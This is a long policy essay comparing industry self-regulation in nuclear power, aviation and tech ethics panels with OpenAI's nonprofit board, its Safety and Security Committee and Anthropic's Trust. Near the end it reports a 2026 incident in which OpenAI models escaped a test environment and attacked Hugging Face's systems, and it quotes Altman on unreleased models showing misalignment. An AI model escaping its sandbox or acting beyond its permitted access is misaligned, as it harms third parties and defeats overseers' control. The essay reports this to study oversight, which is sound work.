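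Conditions for self-regulation in nuclear power were also unusually favourable. King and Lenox note that few companies were involved and that regulation reduced economic competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they lack that protection from competition. A developer that delays a model while its rivals release theirs might lose more than a utility lost by taking a reactor offline for repairs, because the utility's customers could not leave.

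### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. It has long delegated part of this work to the manufacturers' own engineers, who know the design better than officials do and outnumber them. At Boeing, these engineers represented the government while the company paid them. The FAA appointed them individually until 2009, when Boeing began selecting and managing them itself and the FAA began supervising them as a unit.

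Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House Transportation Committee investigated, and its Democratic majority published a final report in September 2020.

The committee found that the arrangement created conflicts of interest that endangered the public. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of respondents, all engineers acting for the FAA, perceived undue pressure, and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers had the knowledge that supporters of internal oversight value and the legal authority to use it, but their careers depended on the company whose work they were judging.

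Boeing also withheld information. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need.

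That group consisted of government officials, and Boeing had no delegated authority over their decision. They did the work themselves but still depended on what the company told them, so delegation was only part of the failure. Any safety committee is similarly dependent if its evidence about a model comes mainly from the people who built it.

#### The 2020 reform

Congress had encouraged fuller use of delegation in a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 it tightened control of delegation through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the law penalizes supervisors who interfere with delegated work. Congress kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not have replaced so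 many specialists.

An expert panel that the act set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its delegated unit had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members, but that they could still do so, particularly through decisions about pay.

Delegation replaced some of the regulator's own work, but unlike forestalling, it left the legal requirement for certification in place. When the system failed, the United States already had a statute to amend and an agency that could ground the aircraft, although the agency did so later than most other countries. A country that relies on voluntary committees would have to create the statute and the agency after the accident.

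An inquiry into a disaster is a poor way to judge how often an arrangement fails. Investigators studied the 737 MAX because it crashed, but Boeing's engineers had certified many other things that caused no trouble. American airlines had a very good safety record in the decade before the crashes, under the same system of delegation. There is no comparable set of aircraft that the FAA certified without manufacturers' help, so the inquiries can show how pressure and secrecy defeated the checks in this case, but not whether full government certification would have been safer overall.

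### Comparison with a trustee body

None of these arrangements has quite the structure of the Trust or the SSC. They differ mainly in who chooses the overseers and what the overseers can do on their own. Some bodies closer to the Trust and the SSC, such as Meta's Oversight Board, arose in the technology industry.

| Body | Who chooses the overseers | Strongest step they can take alone |
|---|---|---|
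| Responsible Care's association | The chemical companies together | Expel a member |
| Self-policing under the EPA | The facility's managers | Report and correct a violation |
| INPO | The nuclear utilities together | Give a bad rating and tell the insurer or the NRC |
| Boeing's delegated engineers | Boeing, with FAA approval of each person since the reform | Refuse to approve a design |
| The Trust | The existing trustees | Replace directors |
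| The SSC | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Halt a release |

On paper, the two AI bodies are stronger than most of the others. Anthropic's trustees could replace a majority of the board, whereas Pate could only urge Philadelphia Electric's directors to hold their executives to account. The SSC can stop a model, while a reactor could keep running however poorly INPO rated it.

Oversight bodies inside AI companies are less able to compare one company with another. INPO's inspectors visited every nuclear plant in the country, so they could tell Philadelphia Electric that its relations with its operators' association were worse than those at any American utility with a national union. A trustee who has seen only one AI developer can't make such comparisons, and may have to take its managers' word that a two-week safety test is normal for the industry. Trustees could ask outside evaluators who have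 worked at several companies, or developers could let each other's safety staff inspect them, although competing AI companies have far more to hide from each other than two electric utilities do.

Oversight bodies inside AI companies also have no comparable regulator to turn to when management refuses to listen. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarizes research by King, who found that effective programmes draw on the coercive power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. INPO could turn to the NRC, and Boeing's engineers could go to the FAA, though some were afraid to. The SSC could turn to California's attorney general, who is not a specialist in AI safety, and Anthropic's trustees could report a breach of the company's safety framework to a state authority. No American agency yet has powers like the NRC's to enter and inspect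 a frontier developer and order it to shut down a dangerous system.

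## Oversight and ethics boards at technology companies since 2016

Over the past decade, technology companies have repeatedly invited outsiders to judge their conduct. The longest-lasting panel is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The independent reviewers of DeepMind Health lasted a little over two years, and Google's AI advisory council lasted nine days. Most members of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned after about four years. None of these panels could appoint a director or hold back a product, so they all had less formal power than the Trust or the SSC. But each ran into a conflict that became public, so there is a record of what happened under pressure.

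### Who pays for Meta's Oversight Board

Lawfare's *General Documents* traces Facebook's Oversight Board to April 2018, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg spoke of "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court". Facebook, now Meta, was then under attack over users' privacy and over hate speech in Myanmar. The board began taking appeals in October 2020.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust reviews the board's budget and formally appoints and removes its members, and the board has its own staff. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board says the trust's terms make these contributions irrevocable and limit their use to the board's work, so Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling.

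Meta can decline to add to the Oversight Board's funding, however. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters, but in May 2026 it agreed to add only $13 million to fund the board through 2028. Earlier in 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding, might end it after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. The board also cannot easily find another funder. It wants to advise AI companies, some of which compete with Meta, but Meta would have to agree to change the board's governing documents. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Meta had not done so by April 2026.

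Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, thinks the funding makes members less willing to push back. For many of them, "it's just a very nice paycheck", she told Platformer in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The article lists several revelations about Meta in 2025 on which the board said little or nothing, including content rules that let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. But the board has also criticized Meta since the cuts. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

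### Binding rulings and optional advice

Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but no statute requires it to. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, describes the board as a body that "exists at the whim of its creator". Still, by the board's account, Meta has honoured every ruling.

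The Oversight Board's power covers very little. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board received about 558,000 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, or one for roughly every 8,600 appeals. Some decisions take most of a year, and by then few people are still looking at the post. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, told Platformer it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts matter much in themselves. He sees them as a way to press for changes in the rules.

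On the rules, the board can only advise. Meta must answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, and it may refuse. The board's headline figure for 2024 was that 74% of its 317 recommendations were in place, in progress or, according to Meta, work it already did. The status table in the same report is less flattering:

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
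| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Outsiders can therefore confirm that Meta at least partly followed about a third of the recommendations. Four months later, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* stated that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them, which is true only if work in progress and unproven claims are counted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share at 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes those whose feasibility the company has only agreed to explore.

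Meta made some substantial changes after recommendations from its Oversight Board. It labels AI-made images and videos partly because the board asked it to. The board also investigated cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them, which meant harmful posts could stay up for weeks. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that it resolved most cases in the cross-check queue 96% faster. A whistleblower had revealed the programme before the board examined it, so public embarrassment may explain part of the improvement.

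### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. The new rules let users call people mentally ill for being gay or transgender.

Meta did not consult the board about the new hate speech rules. "We did not know that they were going to be revising that standard," said Michael McConnell, another co-chair (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech*). Speaking for himself, McConnell added that the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure".

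The board's official response that week was much friendlier, and said the board looked forward to helping shape what it called Meta's renewed push for free speech. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* called the response an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement". The board took a harder line in April, when it decided the first 11 cases in which it considered the changes. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and asked the company to assess their effect on human rights.

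One recommendation was to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules. Meta replied that it was "assessing feasibility", and Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* found no substantive commitment in Meta's answer to that recommendation or to three others in the same case. A reply of this kind can count towards Meta's 80%. Later in 2025 Meta asked the board how to extend Community Notes, the volunteer system that replaced fact-checkers in the United States, to other countries, but it had already made the main decision alone.

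Meta had already withdrawn a request for guidance from its Oversight Board in May 2022, on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. The board called the withdrawal "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). If an advisory body can act only when the company asks, it is easiest to leave out of the decisions that matter most to the company.

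### The board and the Digital Services Act

Platformer reports that Zuckerberg once saw Meta's Oversight Board as protection against onerous regulation. Social Media Today gives nearly the opposite account, saying the board was meant to show how an independent body appointed by government could oversee every platform.

Meta's public statements fit the second account better. In a March 2019 newspaper article, Zuckerberg asked governments for new rules on harmful content and mentioned the planned board in the same passage. In January 2021 Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, referred Facebook's suspension of Trump to the board. He wrote that it would be better if democratically accountable lawmakers set the framework for such decisions, but that Facebook could not avoid making them in the meantime. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*,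 called the board a model that regulators and policymakers "are increasingly looking to". These statements don't settle the motive, because a company can sincerely ask for law and still hope that its own model will shape that law.

If Facebook's Oversight Board was meant to prevent regulation, it failed in Europe. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, two months after the board opened for appeals. The act came into force in November 2022 and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. These platforms must explain their removals to users, assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. No prominent European lawmaker seems to have argued that the board made any of these rules unnecessary.

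The EU's Digital Services Act makes it harder to measure what Meta's Oversight Board has achieved. Since 2024, Meta has told users which specific rule a removed post broke, and the board takes credit for this change. But the Act already required Meta to give European users its reasons for removing posts, and Meta may have found it simpler to treat all users alike. If so, the board was right about the policy, but the law was responsible for much of the change.

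After the act passed, the board's organization helped put it into practice. The act lets users take disputes to independent bodies certified by a national regulator, and the board's trust paid to set one up, the Appeals Centre Europe. These statutory bodies cannot impose a settlement, so the voluntary board has more power over a single post than they do. The board has also published advice on protecting free expression under the EU's rules. Its work complements regulation modestly, since it helps carry out a law that it did nothing to bring about.

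The United States passed no comparable federal law. The constitutional protection of speech and the parties' disagreement about whether platforms remove too much or too little are probably enough to explain why. Klonick does think that fear of regulators mattered to Zuckerberg in 2020, when, in her words, technology companies "couldn't buy the White House". If so, the later cuts fit the economic models of forestalling, in which a company offers less once a law becomes less likely. But Meta was also looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure, which could explain the cuts equally well.

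### Reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, opened a health division in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's kidneys were failing. That July the company appointed nine unpaid reviewers, including the editor of *The Lancet* and a former member of Parliament. They could question staff, commission audits and publish an annual report, but they had no veto.

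The conflict concerned the records of about 1.6 million patients, which the Royal Free, a London hospital group, had given DeepMind to develop and run Streams. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital group had broken the law. The reviewers published their first report the same week. They had hired a security firm to test DeepMind's systems, which is more than many company panels do, but the ruling came from a public authority applying existing law, independently of the reviewers.

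In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google. Five months later Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team, and the panel ended. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British organization and that the panel was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers were independent of DeepMind's managers, but this did not protect the panel from a reorganization by the parent company.

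### Nine days at Google

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but they would have had no power to make decisions.

The dispute was over the council's members. Google had included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

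Google's 2019 AI ethics council is very unlikely to have affected any law in the short time it existed. More can be learned from its failure about how to appoint members. Google chose all eight members itself without publishing a procedure, so it could not defend a disputed choice as the result of a fair process, or replace one member without seeming to take sides. The pressure came from employees and the public, whereas most worries about oversight bodies inside companies concern investors.

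### Resignation at Axon

Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that American police wear. It set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on new products. The board's first report, in June 2019, recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. California banned this use of facial recognition for three years from January 2020. The bill was already moving through the legislature when Axon announced its decision, so the board did not cause the ban, but the bill's supporters could point to a market leader that had given up the technology voluntarily. In December 2025, however, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

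In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of police drones that carried Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger project to put Taser drones inside schools, and the board objected publicly. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignations at almost the same time.

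Resignation is almost the only sanction available to an advisory board. The company loses some of the credibility it gained from the members' names, and outsiders learn of a dispute they might never have heard about. Resignation works best when many members leave together over a single decision that anyone can understand. A lone resignation over the wording of a testing protocol would probably attract little notice.

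Board members can resign in protest only once. After they leave, the company has lost its best-informed critics and can choose replacements, as Axon did when it formed a new advisory council. The threat to resign is also weaker when members value their pay or believe they can do more good by staying. Members of Meta's Oversight Board did not resign en masse in January 2025. Employees can also use the threat against overseers, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

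It is unclear how much the resignations at Axon achieved. The company paused the project after three days of public criticism, much of it from people outside the board. Smith may have acted because of the criticism, because he knew most of the board was about to leave, or both.

### Ethics washing

Ben Wagner gave the best-known version of the critics' charge in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that companies and governments were presenting ethics as an easier alternative to law, so that "ethics" had become a new name for industry self-regulation. Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or ethics panels to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Wagner did not reject every such effort. He set six conditions for taking one seriously:

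- outsiders take part early and regularly;
- somebody independent oversees the process;
- the organization explains how and why it reached its decisions;
- it applies a stable set of standards and can justify them;
- ethics does not replace human rights;
- the organization states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

Google's council met almost none of these conditions. DeepMind Health's reviewers and Axon's board did better, since both published critical reports. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to meeting them all. It has received more than 11,000 public comments, publishes detailed reasons for its decisions, including dissents, and applies international human rights law. It falls short mainly on the second condition, because Meta controls its scope and future income.

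A panel can meet most of Wagner's conditions and still have no influence on the decision that matters most. The conditions cover how a panel works, but they do not require the company to consult it. Meta changed its hate speech rules without asking its board, and Axon announced the school drones after its board had rejected a smaller proposal. A seventh condition requiring the company to consult the panel before any major decision in the panel's field would help.

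The four cases give little support to the claim, also part of the charge of ethics washing, that panels prevent legal regulation. Data protection law applied to the Royal Free, California passed its ban, and the EU regulated Meta. There is stronger evidence that companies hope to avoid regulation, at least for Meta, if Platformer is right about the shield.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti agreed with critics that companies use ethics as cover, but objected that many of them had begun to treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations tool, an alternative to politics or idle theory. For Bietti, moral reasoning has value as a form of inquiry, and people need it to judge both corporate panels and laws, including when they call a company's ethics board a sham.

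Axon's board supports Bietti's argument. Its members examined a product, concluded that the company should not try it, and explained why, which gave opponents of the drones useful reasons. But Bietti's reply defends ethical inquiry much better than it defends ethics boards, so a critic can agree with it and still want a statute. Universities, campaign groups and legislatures can all reason about right and wrong without a company's permission, while a company that sets up a board usually decides which questions the board may answer. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, could rule on a cartoon or a slogan, but its ordinary cases did not cover the rules for chatbots that talk to children.

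### Four famous cases

These panels are well known largely because something went wrong. Journalists wrote about Google's council because it collapsed, and few people outside the police technology business had heard of Axon's board before its members resigned. A panel may leave no public trace if it quietly persuades a company to drop a bad product, or if it meets for years and changes nothing. The four cases therefore don't show how often such panels fail.

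The four cases can refute general claims more easily than they can show how a panel affected regulation. The Digital Services Act shows that a panel does not always prevent a law, but nobody can tell from that case whether the act would have been stricter without Meta's Oversight Board. The cases also show that a company can get around an advisory panel by not consulting it, reorganizing the business or letting its funding dwindle. They do not show whether a company could do the same to a body that elects directors or can halt a release, because none of the four bodies had such powers.

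A fairer test would list every ethics or oversight panel that technology companies have announced since 2016 and follow each one, whether or not it made the news. It would also compare these companies with similar ones that never set up a panel, to see whether legislators treated the two groups differently.

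## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

Unlike the advisory panels at Meta, Google and Axon, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had power over the people who ran the company. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors still governed the whole organization. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

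Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They did so partly out of loyalty and perhaps also for money, since OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats: Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who by then had signed the employees' letter.

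The board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no court or shareholder overruled it. But it could not make the staff stay, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. The directors could have kept control of the organization but lost nearly all its staff.

### The review and the former directors' conclusion

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. It did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had led to it. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

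The crisis was therefore not clearly a case of investors overturning a safety decision. But a board's trust in its chief executive is hard to separate from its oversight of safety. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have overseen safety well even if they had never disagreed with him about it.

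In an essay for *The Economist* that month, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had joined the board believing OpenAI's unusual structure might let it govern itself, but had concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They wanted governments to start writing rules. They also warned that badly designed rules could shield the leading companies from competition, and that regulators could fall under those companies' influence.

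Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account, cited the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They answered the complaint about Altman better than the argument about incentives, because even an honest chief executive faces pressure from investors.

A better reply is that the board handled one dismissal badly. It told the staff almost nothing, gave Microsoft only minutes of warning and had no successor whom employees would accept. The case is also better evidence about removing a popular leader than about delaying a product, since few engineers would resign because a launch slipped by two weeks. The events of 2023 are therefore more relevant to Anthropic's Trust, which works by choosing directors, than to a committee that rules on releases.

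Still, Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is unreliable, which is consistent with an oversight body working on some occasions and collapsing on others. After losing their board seats, they argued publicly for regulation, and Toner made the case to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The failure of an internal oversight body thus gave the campaign for regulation two well-informed advocates, although no federal law followed.

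### A committee that rules on releases

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two days after the essay appeared. Altman was one of its first members, and the committee could only make recommendations. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how the company reorganized it after a 90-day review. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

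Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee depended on management for much of its information. It would also approve a new framework of criteria for launches. Together with the full board, it could delay a launch until the company dealt with its concerns. This power was narrower than the one the old board had used in 2023, and the committee could use it without putting the whole company at risk.

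OpenAI soon cited the SSC's authority to hold back a model as evidence of its own good conduct, in a report on voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). This is a small documented case of a company presenting an internal oversight body as a reason to trust self-governance. It would be evidence of displacement only if an official had then decided that a law could wait, and no official is known to have done so.

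### The agreement with California

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. The business would run itself as a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to the nonprofit losing control, and OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. California's attorney general reached a 28-clause agreement with OpenAI in October 2025.

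| Clauses | Main terms | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Headquarters stay in California; the nonprofit appoints the company's directors; both have the same mission | The nonprofit's board may give up the special shares that carry this control |
| 5–7 | Nonprofit directors owe duties to the mission and the public; the company needs the nonprofit's approval to change its mission or sell major assets | Ordinary contracts and lobbying need no such approval |
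| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | No definition of "safety and security" |
| 9–11 | The SSC has an approval right and can halt a release; its chair can attend the company's board meetings | The documents that set out its powers in detail are not public |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | No measure of success |
| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit staff, research and models free of charge | The nonprofit has to ask |
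| 14–16, 21 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors at the company; yearly training for directors on both boards | The company's board judges independence, and its compliance officer helps give the training |
| 17–18 | A public report every year; meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior managers every quarter | No list of what the report must contain |
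| 19–20 | 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights or a move out of state; experts at the nonprofit's expense | Notice is not a veto |
| 22–28 | California does not object to the restructuring; disputes go to a San Francisco court; only both sides together can end the agreement | No penalties fixed in advance |

Clause 8 is probably the most unusual. Directors of an ordinary PBC may lawfully decide that a small reduction in risk is not worth $500 million, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the money at all in safety decisions. They can still argue that speed serves the mission, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, or because a richer nonprofit could pay for more medical research. A director who wants to release a model for the money can usually find such a reason, and a court would struggle to determine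 the real motive.

The agreement sets no minimum notice period for changes to the SSC's authority. The 21-day rule covers changes to the corporate structure, and the attorney general can bill the nonprofit for experts only in reviews under that rule. California would therefore have more time and money to examine a change of control than a decision to narrow the committee's veto.

Delaware's terms on safety are much the same, including the mission-only rule, the SSC's power to halt releases and its place inside the nonprofit. The state's press release, published by Delaware News, calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety for the whole enterprise. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which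 for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings is thus a second enforcer, in the state whose law defines the directors' duties.

### Why the states built on an inside body

The attorneys general had power over OpenAI only through charity law, and under the original plan the charity would have had no say in the company's decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that keeping the SSC in the nonprofit changed this, because the committee members who approve models are directors of a charity, whose duties the attorneys general can enforce. If the SSC approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle go to court.

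This is the clearest case so far of an embedded body strengthening public oversight. Without a committee inside the charity, the two officials would have had no obvious way to influence a release. The arrangement resembles enforced self-regulation, in which a public authority backs a company's own overseers. But it does not require anyone to tell the state when managers disregard those overseers, a duty Ayres and Braithwaite thought essential. California does not automatically learn what the SSC decides or what the company does not show the committee. Not For Private Gain therefore urged both attorneys general to require that the committee's decisions be recorded in writing when they are made.

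The comparison is less favourable if the attorneys general would otherwise have opposed the restructuring altogether, because the nonprofit would then have kept its direct control over the whole business. Not For Private Gain considers the final deal a large improvement on OpenAI's proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. A committee with an impressive veto may have made that downgrade easier for the attorneys general to accept, though nobody outside the negotiations can say whether it did.

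### Two formal delays

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's use of its power comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its conversion to a for-profit business, and Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026. In the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter mentioned the two formal requests for delay and other times when the committee's requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model.

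None of the advisory panels could have imposed the two delays. The committee's questions may matter more than its formal requests, because a company that expects to be asked for missing test results has a reason to run the tests first. But Kolter's account does not include which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what danger. A week's delay to a minor model would be little evidence of what would happen if the SSC held back a flagship model for three months while a rival took OpenAI's customers.

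Meanwhile, the committee's rules had become outdated. OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for a review at least once a year. (A separate, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers compliance with state and EU law.) In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework for 17 months. It still described the old corporate structure and omitted the SSC's negotiated power to stop a model. It also lacked the promised safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, although OpenAI had just assigned its upcoming model Astra to that level for cyberattacks. In 2024 the company had said that the SSC would approve its framework for launches, so the committee may be partly responsible for the outdated one.

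### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May. Staff who investigated suspicious activity in late June advised that the test did not need to stop. After the models' activity crashed an internal server in early July, the company repaired the server and resumed testing three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and realized this only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

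Each of these was a decision about safety, so it fell under the terms the attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes. If managers told the committee and it let the tests continue, its judgment failed. If they did not tell it, its right to information did little to help when the committee most needed it. Managers may also have passed on the staff's mistaken view that nothing serious was happening, in which case even a diligent committee might have seen no reason to act.

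A veto over releases could not have helped, because these models were still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the finished model shortly before launch. The SSC's authority does extend to development, but to catch a problem during training, a committee needs to hear about odd behaviour within days and know enough to recognize which oddities matter.

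OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation into the incident. That is a proper job for the committee, but an investigator should also ask what the committee itself knew. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, reports that California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, and that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the SSC had ever reassured these officials, it no longer did after the incident.

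### Part-time overseers on two boards

The nonprofit has hired people to run its grants but, as far as Not For Private Gain could find, nobody to help it oversee the company. By September 2026 it also had no chief executive, and all the members of the SSC are part-time directors. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That description is odd because the nonprofit's SSC can overrule the company on safety.

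Clause 13 obliges the company to supply the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, so the company cannot lawfully refuse to fund the committee. If the company and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the SSC really has no staff, either the board has not asked for any or the company is in breach. It seems more likely that the board has not asked, given who sits on it.

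Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board alone, so every other member of the SSC was also a director of the company the committee was supposed to check. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Sitting on both boards lets directors hear about the company's plans early. But the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors is of little use if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves.

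The nonprofit's stake in the company creates another conflict of interest. The stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed.

Other stockholders also have some power over the company's directors. Stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. That percentage will fall if new share sales shrink the nonprofit's stake. Stockholders cannot remove anyone from the nonprofit's board, including Kolter.

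On 9 September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He does not sit on the company's board, and his appointment satisfied clause 14 about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The appointment matters more for the SSC, which gained a member who specializes in the problem that the Hugging Face incident had exposed and who has no duty to the company's stockholders.

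In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He hoped the Safety and Security Committee could help, but he thought that reaching an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

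Christiano's statement is evidence that an embedded overseer can strengthen the case for outside rules. A company that wanted its committee to reassure legislators would be unlikely to choose a member who says this in public. His membership could also weaken the case for outside rules, if people conclude that OpenAI must be in safe hands because such a worried expert agreed to join. Christiano seems to have foreseen this, since he added that joining did not mean he endorsed the company's safety practices.

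### The pauses and who ordered them

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the months after the incident. On 18 August it announced a pause in part of its training and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were hypothetical, and that Altman said unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

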